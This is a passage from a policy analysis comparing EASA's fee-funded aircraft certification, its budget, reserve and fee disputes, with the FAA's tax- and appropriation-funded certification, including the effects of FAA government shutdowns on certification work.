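| € million | 2024, actual | 2025, budget | 2026, budget |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
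| Fees and charges | 135.0 | 140.7 | 171.3 |
| EU subsidy | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.2 |
| Contributions from non-EU countries | 3.5 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Earmarked programmes | 28.5 | – | – |
| Other income | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| "Budgetary corrections" | 0 | 56.1 | 37.6 |
| **Total** | **216.6** | **247.7** | **259.1** |
| Fees as share of total | 62% | 57% | 66% |
| Fees as share without corrections and earmarked programmes | 72% | 73% | 77% |

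The line for "budgetary corrections" holds fee income left over from earlier years. The 2025 entry, €56,098,526, equals the accumulated fee surplus in EASA's accounts at the end of 2024. The same item appears in the accounts as "assigned revenues from previous years". Most of the money is also listed as spending, under "provisions" (€36.0 million in 2026), which means that EASA plans to keep it in reserve. Without the corrections, EASA expects €221.5 million in revenue in 2026, 77 percent of it from fees.

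EASA's dependence on fees was already high and is growing. Fees made up 75 percent of its combined income from fees and the EU subsidy in 2024, the same share as reported for 2011. In 2026 the share is 79 percent. Fee income should rise by 22 percent in a single year, while the subsidy rises by 2 percent. EASA told an advisory body that it expected the new fees to improve its finances considerably, but that it was still working on the subsidy.

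The 2024 column also needs care because most of the apparent deficit comes from earmarked programmes. The budget document gives spending of €247.3 million for that year against revenue of €216.6 million, a gap of €30.8 million. EASA runs the earmarked programmes, such as technical assistance to aviation authorities outside the EU, with separate money, mainly from the Commission. It received €28.5 million for them in 2024 and paid out €25.8 million, but recorded €53.5 million in spending because it enters the money it has committed to projects lasting several years. The final budget result for the agency's ordinary work was a deficit of €3.2 million.

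More fee income does not automatically let EASA hire more staff, because its posts need authorisation under the EU budget. The 2026 plan allows 700 posts, only 15 more than in 2025, plus 106 contract staff and 24 experts on loan from national authorities, both unchanged. Part of the additional income covers costs that would otherwise draw on the reserve, which supplied €18.9 million of the 2025 budget but only €1.6 million of the 2026 budget. If applications rise, the agency has to find much of the extra capacity outside its own payroll.

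### Two accounts and a reserve

EASA has to keep fees in a separate account and track what each activity costs. Some costs clearly belong to either fee-funded or subsidised work, but salaries, rent and computers support both, so EASA's accountants divide those costs between the two. In 2024, EASA split €106.6 million in staff payments this way, assigning €78.2 million to fee-funded work and €28.4 million to subsidised work.

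EASA returns unspent subsidy to the Commission, which it owed €472,303 for 2024, but keeps any surplus from fees. Under Article 126, it can use that surplus to pay for later fee-funded work or "offset losses". EASA also credits its bank interest, €4.0 million in 2024, to the fee account.

This reserve protects EASA against a bad year for the industry. The €37.6 million carried into 2026 equals about two and a half months of fees, which might cover a brief slump but not a long one. The reserve has shrunk from €63.9 million at the start of 2023. In EASA's annual activity report, *CAAR 2024* (2025), the chair of the Management Board called the adoption of the new fees a critical step.

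The accounts are also less separate than they look. The board has agreed that the fee reserve may cover deficits in subsidy-funded work from 2025 to 2027. If that happens, money collected for certificates will help pay for rulemaking or for inspections of national authorities. This would make EASA less likely to neglect work that earns no fees, but it would also make its regulatory work, which taxpayers have funded until now, partly dependent on industry.

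The clearest use of the reserve so far has been to pay for outsourcing. EASA pays national aviation authorities and accredited private bodies to do some certification and oversight on its behalf. National authorities may not charge companies for this work, so EASA reimburses them. It spent €22.6 million on outsourced certification in 2024, 15 percent more than the year before. According to the accounts, the increase was due partly to more applications than expected and partly to a shortage of EASA's own staff.

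In a Management Board decision of 3 June, EASA (2026) added €3.5 million from the reserve to its outsourcing budget of €26 million. EASA said it needed more mainly because applications in some areas of oversight, including flight simulators, had exceeded expectations and air travel had become more expensive. The outsourcing budget also covers about 3,500 time-and-materials contracts, so EASA knows the final cost only at the end of the year.

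This is modest evidence for the claim that fees let capacity follow demand. EASA could respond within the year using money that companies had already paid, without asking a parliament for a new appropriation. But the decision concerned oversight and travel costs more than the certification of new aircraft. It also includes no waiting times, so it does not show whether the extra money shortened any queue.

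### How much the largest payers contribute

EASA's accounts and budget do not show how much Airbus or any other single company pays. The accounts do list fee revenue by type of task, which is enough to set rough limits on that amount.

In 2024, EASA earned €131.2 million in fees and charges, after adjusting for payments that belonged to other years. Applications for type certificates brought in €9.0 million, or 7 percent. Annual fees from holders of existing certificates brought in €23.6 million. The largest item was €24.8 million for the surveillance of foreign maintenance organisations, the repair companies outside the EU that work on European aircraft. Each company pays a basic surveillance fee of at most €110,920 in 2026, plus supplements for the kinds of work it does, so this income comes from many companies.

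Annual and surveillance fees in the five biggest categories made up 58 percent of the total. EASA keeps collecting them when manufacturers postpone new projects, so it is less vulnerable to a slump than an authority funded by application fees would be. For the same reason, a surge in applications for new types adds less to its income than the simple theory of fees would suggest.

An aircraft manufacturer pays mainly for type certificates, changes to its designs, and the approval of its design office and factories. These categories brought in about €73 million in 2024, or 56 percent of fee revenue. That money came from makers of aircraft, helicopters, engines and equipment in Europe and abroad, so the biggest of them must have paid well under half of all fees.

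The table uses the 2026 rates to give a closer estimate of what a hypothetical manufacturer in the highest size brackets would owe in a busy year. It is not a reconstruction of Airbus's bill.

| What the manufacturer pays for | Cost in 2026 |
|---|---:|
| Annual fees for three EU types over 150,000 kg | €4.9 million |
| Annual fee for one EU type of 55,000 to 150,000 kg | €1.4 million |
| Surveillance of a design organisation with over 7,000 staff | €4.0 million |
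| Surveillance of a production organisation with over 20,000 staff | €3.9 million |
| Application for one new type over 150,000 kg | €2.9 million |
| Two highly complex changes to types over 150,000 kg | €2.2 million |
| **Total** | **€19.3 million** |

This bill is 11 percent of the fees EASA expects in 2026. A real manufacturer might hold more certificates, make more changes or own a helicopter business with its own approvals, which could make its share considerably higher. But its bill would have to more than triple to reach the dominant payer's 40 percent share in the earlier model.

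Sanctions on Russia and Belarus have cost EASA around €5 million a year in fees since 2022. The imaginary manufacturer pays almost four times as much. If EASA lost those fees, it could not raise its rates to make up the difference without the Commission.

A manufacturer that wants to sell in the EU has no alternative to EASA. Some airlines and training organisations that operate in several member states have more choice, because EU law lets them ask to move from their national authority to EASA. If EASA wanted their business, it might have a reason to seem accommodating, but the sums are still small. Air operator certificates, the approvals that airlines need, earned EASA about €1.2 million in 2024.

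## How the United States pays for FAA certification

If Corvane were an American company, it would pay the FAA no fee for the type certificate of its nineteen-seat aeroplane. Most of the money for the FAA's review would come from airline passengers through the trust fund, and Congress would have to make two separate decisions before the FAA could spend it on the engineers who read Corvane's test reports.

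### From a ticket to the certification engineers

At the 2025 rates listed by the Congressional Research Service, a passenger who buys a domestic ticket with a base fare of $300 and changes planes once owes a 7.5 percent ticket tax ($22.50) plus $5.20 for each of the two flights, or $32.90 in all. International passengers pay $22.90 for each arrival or departure. Air cargo and fuel are also taxed. Airlines pay a tax of 4.3 cents a gallon on jet fuel, while general aviation (private and business flying) pays 21.8 cents. The Treasury transfers an amount equal to the revenue from these taxes to the Airport and Airway Trust Fund. The Congressional Research Service put that revenue at more than $18.7 billion for fiscal year 2025. Tang and Elias report in *The Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF)* (2017) that taxes on carrying passengers supplied nearly 70 percent of the total in fiscal year 2016.

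Congress set up the Airport and Airway Trust Fund in 1970 to pay for expanding airports and the air traffic system. The fund also helps pay for certification because the FAA's safety staff and air traffic controllers share one budget account, called Operations. Passengers' ticket taxes therefore help pay for certification along with the much larger cost of running the airways.

Congress must first pass an authorisation, which permits the government to collect the taxes and spend from the fund for several years. The current one, the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024, runs to the end of fiscal year 2028. Between 1996 and 2011 Congress let the authority to tax lapse three times, which cost the fund about $5.4 billion in all, according to Tang and Elias.

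The second decision is the yearly appropriation. The authorisation act also names an amount for each year, but these amounts have not capped appropriations. The act authorised $13.35 billion for Operations in fiscal year 2026, and Congress appropriated $13.71 billion. For the whole agency, the FAA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Submission* (2025) requested $22.0 billion. Congress provided $22.2 billion, according to *House Passes FY26 Funding Bills for DOT/FAA and Other Departments*, a bulletin from AAAE, an association of airport executives. The FAA's total is $22.6 billion because it includes another $369 million in infrastructure money for airport grants.

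| Level | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request | Staff, 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole FAA | $20,989 million | $22,577 million | $22,357 million | 44,846 |
| Operations account | $13,483 million | $13,710 million | $14,192 million | 39,645 |
| Aviation Safety | $1,832 million | $1,800 million | $1,836 million | 7,482 |
| Aircraft Certification Service | – | $379 million | – | about 1,300 |

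The first three rows come from the FAA's 2027 budget request. They count staff as full-time equivalents and exclude supplementary infrastructure money. The $379 million is the amount in the House of Representatives' bill for 2026, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025), and matches the AIA's figure for that year. Aviation Safety's budget fell slightly in 2026, when a reorganisation moved about 200 of its staff, none of them inspectors or engineers, to a new office.

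If the FAA divided each dollar of ticket tax in the same proportions as its 2026 budget, 61 cents would go to Operations. Of that, 8 cents would go to Aviation Safety, including less than 2 cents for the Aircraft Certification Service. The passenger with the $300 fare would contribute about 55 cents to the service. That money would pay for writing design standards, overseeing factories and monitoring aircraft already flying, as well as issuing new certificates.

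Certification competes with much larger items in the FAA's budget. For 2027 the FAA requested $176.5 million for new or expanded programmes in the Operations account. More than half, $95.4 million, was for hiring and training air traffic controllers. Aviation Safety's share was $21.8 million and 154 positions: 63 for supervising air traffic services, 46 mainly for drones and other new kinds of aircraft, and 45 for overseeing manufacturers and operators. Of those 45, 24 are in the Aircraft Certification Service. They would increase its staff by just under 2 percent, although the FAA acknowledges in the same request that it has a growing backlog of aircraft certifications. The House Appropriations Committee has since proposed $22.665 billion for the whole agency in 2027, about $308 million more than the FAA requested.

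Once Congress has divided up the money, the FAA has limited freedom to move it. Shifting more than $5 million between programmes requires a formal procedure with the appropriations committees. The FAA complains that this threshold has not changed in about 20 years and wants to raise it to $30 million or 10 percent of a programme, whichever is less. EASA could draw on its fee reserve within the year to cover extra work, but the FAA would usually have to notice the work, include it in the next budget request and wait for Congress. Even then, the FAA counts the 24 new certification positions as only 12 full-time staff in their first year.

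The FAA estimates how many people it will need. Its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*, which Congress requires every year, describes a model that multiplies the average time each task takes by the number of tasks expected over the next ten years. Staff then adjust the results for fast-growing areas such as drones. The results are used in preparing the budget request, but Congress does not have to follow them.

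Recruitment and retention, as well as money, limit the FAA's staffing. The FAA hired 60 safety engineers in fiscal year 2025 and lost 91, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. It planned to hire 90 in 2026, but it competes for them with the aerospace industry, and its safety staff are on average 46 years old when they join. EASA recruits the same kinds of specialists and reported a staff shortage in 2024.

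### How much comes from taxes on flying

The share of the FAA's money that comes from the trust fund has varied a great deal. The first column of percentages below covers the whole agency, and the second covers only the Operations account, which pays for certification.

| Fiscal year | Share of all FAA funding | Share of Operations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2012 | 71% | 52% |
| 2013 | 71% | 54% |
| 2014 | 80% | 67% |
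| 2015 | 93% | 88% |
| 2016 | 88% | 80% |
| 2020 | – | 99% |
| 2022 | – | 56% |
| 2023 | 87% | 84% |
| 2024 | 94% | 95% |
| 2025 | 93% | 90% |
| 2027 (request) | 97% | 96% |

The figures up to 2016 come from Tang and Elias, and the agency-wide shares for 2023 and 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service. The other figures are calculated from the amounts in the FAA's 2027 budget request and exclude supplementary infrastructure money.

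General taxation pays the rest, on the argument that aviation safety benefits everyone. This "public interest" contribution is meant to equal what the armed forces, other government users and untaxed beneficiaries would have paid if the FAA had charged them, but it has ranged from nothing in 2000 to 38 percent of FAA appropriations in 1997. Tang and Elias find that it tends to rise when the economy slows and tax revenue falls.

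The pandemic was the most severe test of this arrangement. Congress suspended the taxes on tickets, cargo and airline fuel for most of 2020, when few people were flying. An authority that could spend only what those taxes brought in would have had to make deep cuts. The FAA's Operations appropriation rose from $10.6 billion in 2020 to $11.4 billion in 2022, when Congress took $5.0 billion of it from general taxation. The FAA's certification money therefore did not fall with the industry's income, whereas theory predicts that fee income would have. But this protection depended on Congress choosing to spend more, which no rule required.

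The fund held more than $17.6 billion in cash in 2025, but the FAA had already committed most of it to projects. The Congressional Research Service put the uncommitted reserve at $4.8 billion, enough for about two and a half months of FAA spending. EASA's reserve covers about the same number of months of its fees, but EASA needs only its own board's approval to use it, whereas the FAA needs an appropriation.

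Airlines increasingly charge separately for services that fares once included, and the ticket tax generally does not apply to those charges. Baggage fees alone brought airlines about $7.27 billion in 2024. Taxing them at 7.5 percent would have raised $545 million, considerably more than the budget of the Aircraft Certification Service.

### Whether tax money makes the FAA independent

The FAA does not stand to lose an applicant's money by refusing a type certificate. In the model of refusal described earlier, A (the payment due only on approval) and F (the applicant's yearly fees) are both zero or close to it. Refusing a design from Corvane or Boeing would not reduce the trust fund's revenue, because passengers would keep paying tax on flights in older aircraft. On this narrow test, the American system removes financial dependence on applicants more completely than EASA's does.

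Manufacturers still have an interest in the FAA's budget. In 2025 GAMA (2025), an association of general aviation manufacturers, sent its members to meet legislators with talking points that included a request for "robust funding and resources" for the Aircraft Certification Service, including training and technical expertise. GAMA argued that the service provides critical safety oversight and works with authorities abroad to keep competition fair for American manufacturers. When Congress agreed the 2026 budget, the Aerospace Industries Association praised its support for certification and its $10 million in workforce grants reserved for manufacturers. The association also welcomed the House committee's bill for 2027, which it said included several of its priorities, among them a stronger certification process.

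Manufacturers have good reason to want a bigger FAA certification budget, because an extra FAA engineer costs them nothing and may shorten their wait. Fees have to cover an extra EASA engineer, so a European manufacturer has to weigh a shorter wait against a higher bill. As one would expect, ERA and the European Business Aviation Association argued about charges, while GAMA asked for more spending. Manufacturers' lobbying in Washington therefore works against underfunding, at least for certification.

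Lobbying can also affect what the FAA does with its money. AIN reported that the House's 2026 bill directed the agency to digitise and modernise certification, work towards greater international harmonisation and reduce its backlog of regulations. These aims may well be sensible, but they also suit manufacturers. In the clearest case of an industry group getting its wording into an appropriation, NBAA, which represents business aviation, championed a clause that stops the FAA from using its money to plan the separation or privatisation of air traffic control. The House included the clause in its 2026 package.

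Trade associations like to take credit for what legislators do, and Congress might have passed the same provisions without them. These statements do show that industry has effective access to the people who set the FAA's budget. But none of them is about an individual certificate, and it would take evidence from particular cases to show whether anyone has used that access to change a technical decision.

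Airlines are in a different position from manufacturers because they collect the ticket tax, pay fuel tax and buy the aircraft, and are also regulated by the FAA. Their main dispute over funding is with general aviation. Airlines have long argued that corporate jet operators should pay more into the trust fund. The operators reply that the air traffic system exists mainly for airlines and that their own flights add little to its cost. Certification hardly features in this dispute because it accounts for so little of the spending.

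### The fees the FAA does charge

The FAA collected $175 million in fees in fiscal year 2025, but very little of it had to do with certification.

| Fee | 2025, actual | 2027, estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flights crossing US-controlled airspace without landing | $161.1 million | $173.7 million |
| Foreign repair stations and certification | $11.3 million | $12.7 million |
| Drone registration | $1.4 million | $1.9 million |
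| Civil aviation registry | $1.1 million | $1.4 million |
| Aeronautical charts | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$175.0 million** | **$189.7 million** |

The largest fee, the overflight fee, applies to aircraft that use American air traffic control without taking off or landing in the United States. Their passengers pay no US ticket tax, so without the fee these flights would use the service for free. Congress authorised the fee in 1996. The proceeds go to Essential Air Service, a programme that subsidises flights to small and isolated communities, rather than to the FAA. *Aviation User Fees*, a spending schedule from the White House budget office, also lists $41 million to repay infrastructure money that the FAA had advanced to that programme.

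The second fee is for approving repair companies abroad that want to work on American aircraft. This is closer to EASA's model, since EASA's largest source of fees is approving repair companies outside Europe to work on European aircraft.

Congress decides which new fees the FAA may collect, as it did for overflights, and what happens to the money. The Operations text in the FAA's 2027 request would let the agency add to its appropriation any money it receives for issuing, renewing or changing certificates, including those for aircraft. If Congress authorised a charge for type certificates, this clause would allow the FAA to spend the proceeds on certification, unlike those from the overflight fee. The clause does not itself set any fee.

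Congress has been reluctant to impose user fees, but it recently made an exception for commercial space. The revenue will add to the appropriation for the FAA's space office. When the FAA submitted its 2027 request, the Department of Transportation was still estimating how much the fee would raise. According to the FAA, demand for launches and re-entries has grown by 52.7 percent since fiscal year 2023 while the number of staff has stayed the same, and a backlog of licences has built up. The FAA gave these figures to justify a bigger budget, and they concern rockets rather than aircraft, but they fit the prediction that applications will outgrow staff under appropriations.

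### Why user fees kept failing in Congress

Several presidents have tried to shift part of the FAA's costs from taxes to direct charges. The proposals that Tang and Elias describe were for air traffic services, which account for most of the spending, and not for type certificates. They still show who resists aviation fees and why.

The Clinton and George W. Bush administrations both proposed user charges for air traffic services, but neither won enough support in Congress. A 2007 Senate bill would have charged $25 a flight to modernise the air traffic system, but business and general aviation groups opposed it and it made little progress. The Obama administration later proposed charging commercial and general aviation jets and turboprops $100 a flight in controlled airspace. The charge would have raised about $1.1 billion a year, but the administration dropped it from its last two budgets.

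Supporters argued that it was fair for users to pay for the system, since many Americans rarely fly while others use it intensively. A flat charge per flight would also have moved some of the cost from airline passengers to private jets, as the airlines wanted. Some in general aviation argued that the airways are a public good and that the government should pay for them entirely. They also feared that a small fee would be the first step towards funding the whole system through user charges. They were less concerned about the amount of the first fee than about the power to charge it, because a later Congress could raise the fee.

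In 2016 a House committee approved a more radical plan to move air traffic control to a separate corporation that could charge some flights, mainly commercial ones. NBAA's clause now blocks this kind of separation. Under some versions of the idea, aviation taxes would still have paid for the FAA's other work, so certification could have remained tax-funded even if air traffic control had not.

Pilots and airlines would not directly pay a charge for type certificates. A few large manufacturers would probably pay most of it, and they would have reason to object because they now get the FAA's work without a fee and can lobby for more of it. To recover the full $379 million budget of the Aircraft Certification Service, the FAA would have to collect about 33 times the fees it expected from foreign repair stations and certification in 2026. General aviation, especially makers of small aircraft,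 would also fear the charge as a first step toward more fees, unless Congress copied EASA's low rates for those makers.

### The part that manufacturers already pay for

American manufacturers still bear some of the cost of certification because the FAA delegates some of the work. According to the FAA's workforce plan, at the end of 2025 the Aircraft Certification Service oversaw 1,889 designees (individuals who make findings on the FAA's behalf) and 63 organisations with similar powers. The designees alone outnumber the service's employees, although many may do this work only part-time.

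When a designee is the applicant's employee or contractor, the applicant pays for the work. Corvane's 40,000 hours of compliance work might divide into 25,000 hours by its own designees and 15,000 by FAA staff, including the time spent supervising the designees. At €150 an hour, Corvane would pay €3.75 million and the public budget €2.25 million. The FAA's accounts would then show less than two-fifths of the cost, which could make the American system look far more efficient than one in which the authority did all the work. This split is invented, but anyone comparing the Aircraft Certification Service's $379 million with EASA's fees would need to know the real one.

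Delegation also brings back a financial tie that public funding was supposed to remove, because the applicant pays the designee's salary however Congress funds the agency. A manufacturer has no say in an FAA engineer's promotion, but a designee who finds that a design needs another test has to tell their own employer. Inquiries into the 737 MAX examined this conflict closely. The FAA has since revised its rules for delegated organisations to implement a 2020 law, with clearer procedures for identifying and dealing with interference by the company.

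## What happened when the money ran short or stopped

Since 2005 EASA has had two deficits and a slump, and the FAA has had a round of budget cuts and three long shutdowns. These episodes come close to natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A dispute in Congress can interrupt the FAA's funding, but it does not make a wing design harder to check, so if certification stops during the dispute and restarts afterwards, the lack of money is the likely reason. No episode is a perfect natural experiment. A pandemic, for example, cuts an authority's income but also stops its engineers from travelling.

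### EASA's first prices, 2005 to 2007

The European Commission set EASA's first fees in March 2005, about eighteen months after the agency took over certification. EASA was still recruiting and had little experience of what its work cost. By early 2006 it expected its certification income for the year to fall €15 million short and warned that it might have to quadruple its hourly rate. Manufacturers on both sides of the Atlantic reacted angrily, according to Flight International (2006).

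A new authority that has to recover its full costs can easily reach such a figure. Suppose that offices, computers and managers cost €12 million a year and an expert's time costs €60 an hour. The full cost is €120 an hour if the authority bills 200,000 hours, but €300 if it bills only 50,000. EASA had overheads of this kind to recover. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 779/2006* (2006), which revised the fees that May, treated infrastructure, management and even part of the cost of writing rules as costs of certification.

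Before the hourly rate went up, the Commission proposed a substantial increase in the EU contribution, along with revised fees, at a meeting of EASA's Management Board on 26 April 2006. The proposal left hourly rates unchanged, in line with the Commission's policy of supporting small and medium-sized firms. The new regulation, which took effect a month later, required applicants to pay in full before EASA issued a certificate, unless the agency and the applicant agreed otherwise. It also revised the scales for approved organisations. One scale ran from a coefficient of 0.1, for firms with up to €500,000 of relevant business, to 600 for firms with more than €750 million, so the largest firms paid 6,000 times as much as the smallest.

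The regulation's preamble adds that payment procedures should not slow down certification, which suggests that delays were a concern. Neither the preamble nor Flight International mentions a project that the shortfall delayed.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 593/2007* (2007) then provided a lasting settlement. It required fees to cover all the costs of certification, including continuing oversight, from June 2007. EASA initially charged €225 an hour, and the rates rose with inflation every year. The current rate of €347 is 54 percent higher, an average increase of about 2.3 percent a year.

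The 2007 rules also let an applicant ask EASA to work faster than its standard procedures allowed. If the executive director agreed, the applicant paid a higher fee to cover the extra cost. The money paid for more staff time and did not change the technical requirements. In the earlier example, Corvane could have paid to shorten the ten months its test reports went unread, but it would still have had to do the further test.

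Manufacturers influenced the outcome in 2006, since taxpayers covered part of a gap that higher hourly rates would otherwise have filled. That is evidence of influence over the price of certification, but it doesn't show whether EASA assessed anyone's design less strictly.

### The pandemic slump

EASA ended 2020 with a surplus on its fee-funded work, although theory predicts that a fee-funded authority will run short of money when its industry does. Airlines grounded much of the world's fleet that year, and EASA's fee revenue fell by €18 million, or 15 percent. That figure comes from the European Parliament's *2020 discharge*, the procedure by which Parliament approves the agency's accounts. The surplus was €9.4 million, which raised EASA's reserve from €51.5 million to €60.9 million.

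Steady income from annual and surveillance fees explains part of this, but spending also fell. EASA's *2021 Final Annual Accounts* report lower expenditure on outsourced certification, travel and meetings in both pandemic years. The cost of EASA's own staff hardly changed, at €97.5 million in 2020 and €98.6 million in 2021. EASA could therefore save money by outsourcing less, without dismissing specialists it would need again.

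Some of the surplus came from timing, because EASA's budget counts cash when it arrives and the agency invoices most fees in advance. During 2020 the amount it had invoiced for later periods rose by €7.7 million. If each fee is spread over the period it covers, the agency as a whole lost €0.6 million in 2020 and had a surplus of €5.0 million in 2021, so it avoided a crisis by this measure too.

EASA had enough money in 2020 to wait for some of its fees. AviTrader (2020) reported that the agency paused the late-payment period until 1 July for invoices issued from February to June, and sent out its annual fee invoices in August instead of June. Companies still owed the full amounts. EASA set aside an extra €0.8 million in 2020 in case customers did not pay, and reversed almost all of it the next year.

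The slump's effect on certification itself is less clear. EASA recruited cautiously, moved people between units and ended 2020 with 641 of its 680 authorised posts filled. Meanwhile, because Britain had left the EU, EASA took back oversight of 129 foreign organisations that the British authority had been handling on its behalf. Some applicants may well have waited longer. But travel bans would have delayed inspections under any funding system, and the accounts contain no waiting times that could separate the two causes.

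### A deficit in busy years

EASA's next deficit came when business was good.

| € million | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fee revenue | 99.1 | 119.0 | 131.2 |
| Staff costs, whole agency | 97.5 | 112.9 | 121.9 |
| Outsourcing, travel and other contracts | 29.3 | 59.4 | 62.0 |
| Result on fee-funded work | +9.4 | −4.2 | −3.7 |
| Fee reserve at year end | 60.9 | 59.8 | 56.1 |

The third row includes projects that the Commission and others pay for separately, so fees did not have to cover all of that increase. The table still shows why a busy year can be worse for EASA's finances than a quiet one. Between 2020 and 2024 fee revenue grew by 32 percent and staff costs by 25 percent, but the outsourcing and travel that the pandemic had suspended also resumed. Under a flat fee, a project that needs more outsourced hours brings in no extra money.

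EASA controls only some of these costs. EU-wide rules determine its pay rises, which added 4.2 percent to the net pay of its Cologne staff from July 2024. Pension contributions for fee-funded staff rose by 19 percent that year. The fees lost to sanctions on Russia and Belarus exceeded the deficit in either 2023 or 2024, although EASA also had less work to do for those customers. Without bank interest, the 2024 deficit on fee-funded work would have been €7.7 million, about twice the reported figure, according to EASA's accounts.

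None of this stopped certification. EASA's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report (CAAR) 2024* records that the agency recruited 49 people that year and had 97.5 percent of its posts filled at year-end. EASA also finished certifying the A321XLR in July. The reserve covered the losses and would have lasted another fifteen years at the 2024 rate. But in its 2025 budget, EASA planned to use €18.9 million of the reserve, a rate that would have emptied it in about three years.

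The Hellenic Civil Aviation Authority (2024) reported that on 10 and 11 December 2024 EASA's Management Board heard the results of a study on sustainable funding. The same month, EASA proposed new fees to the Commission. Flottau described the increase as significant in *EASA Proposes Higher Fees Starting In 2026*.

Business aviation objected most publicly. Agko (2025), in *EBAA Responds to EASA's TCO Fee Proposal*, complained that EASA had not explained the costs behind its new charges for foreign operators. EASA proposed charging between €750 and €3,000 to authorise such an operator, while the British authority charged £96. Agko also objected that EASA was taking on work unrelated to safety, such as sustainability, and argued that EU institutions should pay for it. The airlines' international association, IATA, and the business aviation association co-signed a letter of protest, which they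 sent to national aviation authorities and presented at a UN aviation assembly in Montreal. Regional airlines commented through EASA's advisory body, and ERA reports that EASA published a joint response to the comments.

EASA's *MAB Minutes of the Meeting* (2025) reports that the charges for foreign operators drew more feedback than any other part of the proposal. Those operators had paid only about €0.3 million in 2024, but airlines stood to lose more than that if other countries imposed charges in return. Manufacturers had been angry in 2006. This time their bills, though much larger than the foreign operators', caused less public argument, perhaps because the increase was far less than fourfold.

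EASA replied that it would monitor the effects of the foreign-operator charges and, if necessary, reassess them with the Commission. The final scale also moved some of the burden to big fleets, because its highest annual monitoring fee was twice the €6,000 Agko had described in September.

Agko's complaint about unrelated work has some merit, because EASA's board has allowed the fee reserve to cover deficits in subsidised activities. In the 2026 budget, fee income rose 22 percent and the EU subsidy rose 2 percent, which did little to rebalance the two sources. Within operational spending, EASA raised the certification line by 8 percent and cut the rulemaking line by 16 percent, to €1.3 million. The rulemaking line had been €1.8 million in 2024. These lines exclude salaries, so they do not show how many people write rules, but the changes are consistent with the prediction that a fee-funded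 authority will put paid work first.

The new fees came three years after the first of these deficits. Without a reserve, EASA would have had to make cuts in the meantime. It will take time to build expertise with the extra money. EASA's 2026 plan adds 16 posts in the two most junior professional grades and removes one assistant post.

### Cuts and shutdowns at the FAA

An American agency without an appropriation has to stop most of its work at once. It may continue only work that protects life and property or that the law otherwise requires. Inspecting aircraft in service qualifies, but checking a new design usually does not, because nobody is flying in it yet.

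In March 2013, automatic cuts across the federal budget, known as sequestration, reduced the FAA's funding but did not shut the agency down. The FAA put staff on unpaid leave in April, and flights ran late. Within days, Congress let the agency use money meant for airport grants to bring the staff back. Congress was responding to the delays, so its decision provides little evidence of how the cuts affected certification.

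In October of the same year, the government shut down. Boeing was flight-testing the 787-9, a longer version of its 787 airliner, and AirInsight warned that a long shutdown could delay it. It expected little effect on the older 737, because the FAA had delegated the approvals to Boeing employees, who were still at work. Boeing's newer factory in Charleston had less delegated authority and was more exposed to delays. The 787-9 still entered service in 2014, as planned. The measurable damage came from the closure of the office that registers aircraft, which held up almost $2 billion in transactions. Congress later classed that office as essential.

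The shutdown that began on 22 December 2018 lasted five weeks. Fortune (2019) reported that it halted work on certifying new aircraft. The FAA sent home about 3,000 safety inspectors. FLYING reported that the agency recalled about 800 of them in the second week, but Fortune wrote on 10 January that it had only just begun to recall a handful. The recalled inspectors went mainly to airline operations and critical parts of manufacturing, so new designs had to wait.

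Gulfstream said that the shutdown had affected certification of its G600 business jet but that it still expected the aircraft to enter service in 2019, according to AviTrader. Gulfstream did not say how long the delay would be, and these reports name no other certification project. The shutdown also held up finished aircraft. American Airlines had two new Boeing 737 MAX 8s standing idle, and United was waiting for approval to use a new Boeing and a new Airbus. The FAA has to approve each addition to an airline's fleet, so a shutdown can also keep an aircraft that Europe has already certified out of service.

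Certification had been at a standstill for weeks when the shutdown ended. According to FLYING, it ended because a shortage of air traffic controllers began to slow flights. Congress and the president settled the same day, responding, as politicians had in 2013, to delays that passengers could see.

The 2025 shutdown began on 1 October and lasted six weeks. AOPA's *How the government shutdown is affecting the FAA* reports that the agency planned to send home 11,322 of its 44,829 employees, about a quarter. FLYING's *FAA to Furlough 11,300 Workers During Shutdown* gives 11,332. Neither figure shows how many worked in certification. The fullest account of what happened to certification staff comes from James Viola, GAMA's president and a former FAA employee, who testified to a Senate subcommittee days after the shutdown ended. He said the FAA had sent home a significant number of aircraft certification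 staff and recalled some of them over the following weeks (*Testimony of James A. Viola*, 2025).

During the shutdown the FAA could not accept or work on any new application for a design or production approval, including applications to change aircraft already in service, such as by fitting new seats or electronics. Rulemaking also stopped, including work on modernising the certification rules for large aeroplanes. The shutdown therefore affected both work for applicants and work for the general public, as theory predicts for an authority that earns nothing from either.

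Existing projects fared better. Manufacturers continued much of their certification work through delegation, and FAA staff who could not travel watched some tests by video. Viola presented this as a success for delegation, and it was a success for his members. But the agency could not fully supervise the manufacturers' employees who were making findings on its behalf, or appoint new ones. The lapse in public funding therefore made the FAA more dependent on the companies it regulates, while leaving it with fewer people to check their work.

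### Why six weeks can cost months

Viola expected the backlog in flight testing to delay manufacturers for several months. He was speaking for an industry that wanted more money for the FAA, and his estimate was a forecast. Simple arithmetic shows that it is plausible. Suppose that a group of specialists is normally busy for a share u of its time, and that a shutdown stops its work for D weeks while requests keep arriving. The group returns to D × u weeks of extra work and can only use its spare time to clear it, which takes

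D × u / (1 − u)

weeks. After a six-week shutdown, the results are as follows.

| Share of time normally booked | Weeks needed to clear the backlog |
|---:|---:|
| 60% | 9 |
| 80% | 24 |
| 90% | 54 |

If Corvane had booked an FAA test pilot for the third week of the shutdown, it could not simply move the flight to the seventh week, because other companies had already booked that time. If specialists who were 90 percent booked worked 10 percent overtime, they would clear the backlog in 27 weeks instead of 54. In late 2025 this was harder because many employees had to take their remaining leave by 10 January or lose it. Viola asked the government to extend that deadline.

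A shutdown can also reduce the number of specialists. When the 2025 shutdown began, the FAA was recruiting about 600 engineers, pilots, inspectors and technical staff for its safety organisation, or about 8 percent of that organisation's workforce. Viola warned that some of them might look for other jobs. He said that a new certification engineer needs six to twelve months of training to become productive, and a flight-test pilot needs several years. His testimony came too early to include the number who withdrew, which would show whether the lasting damage was serious.

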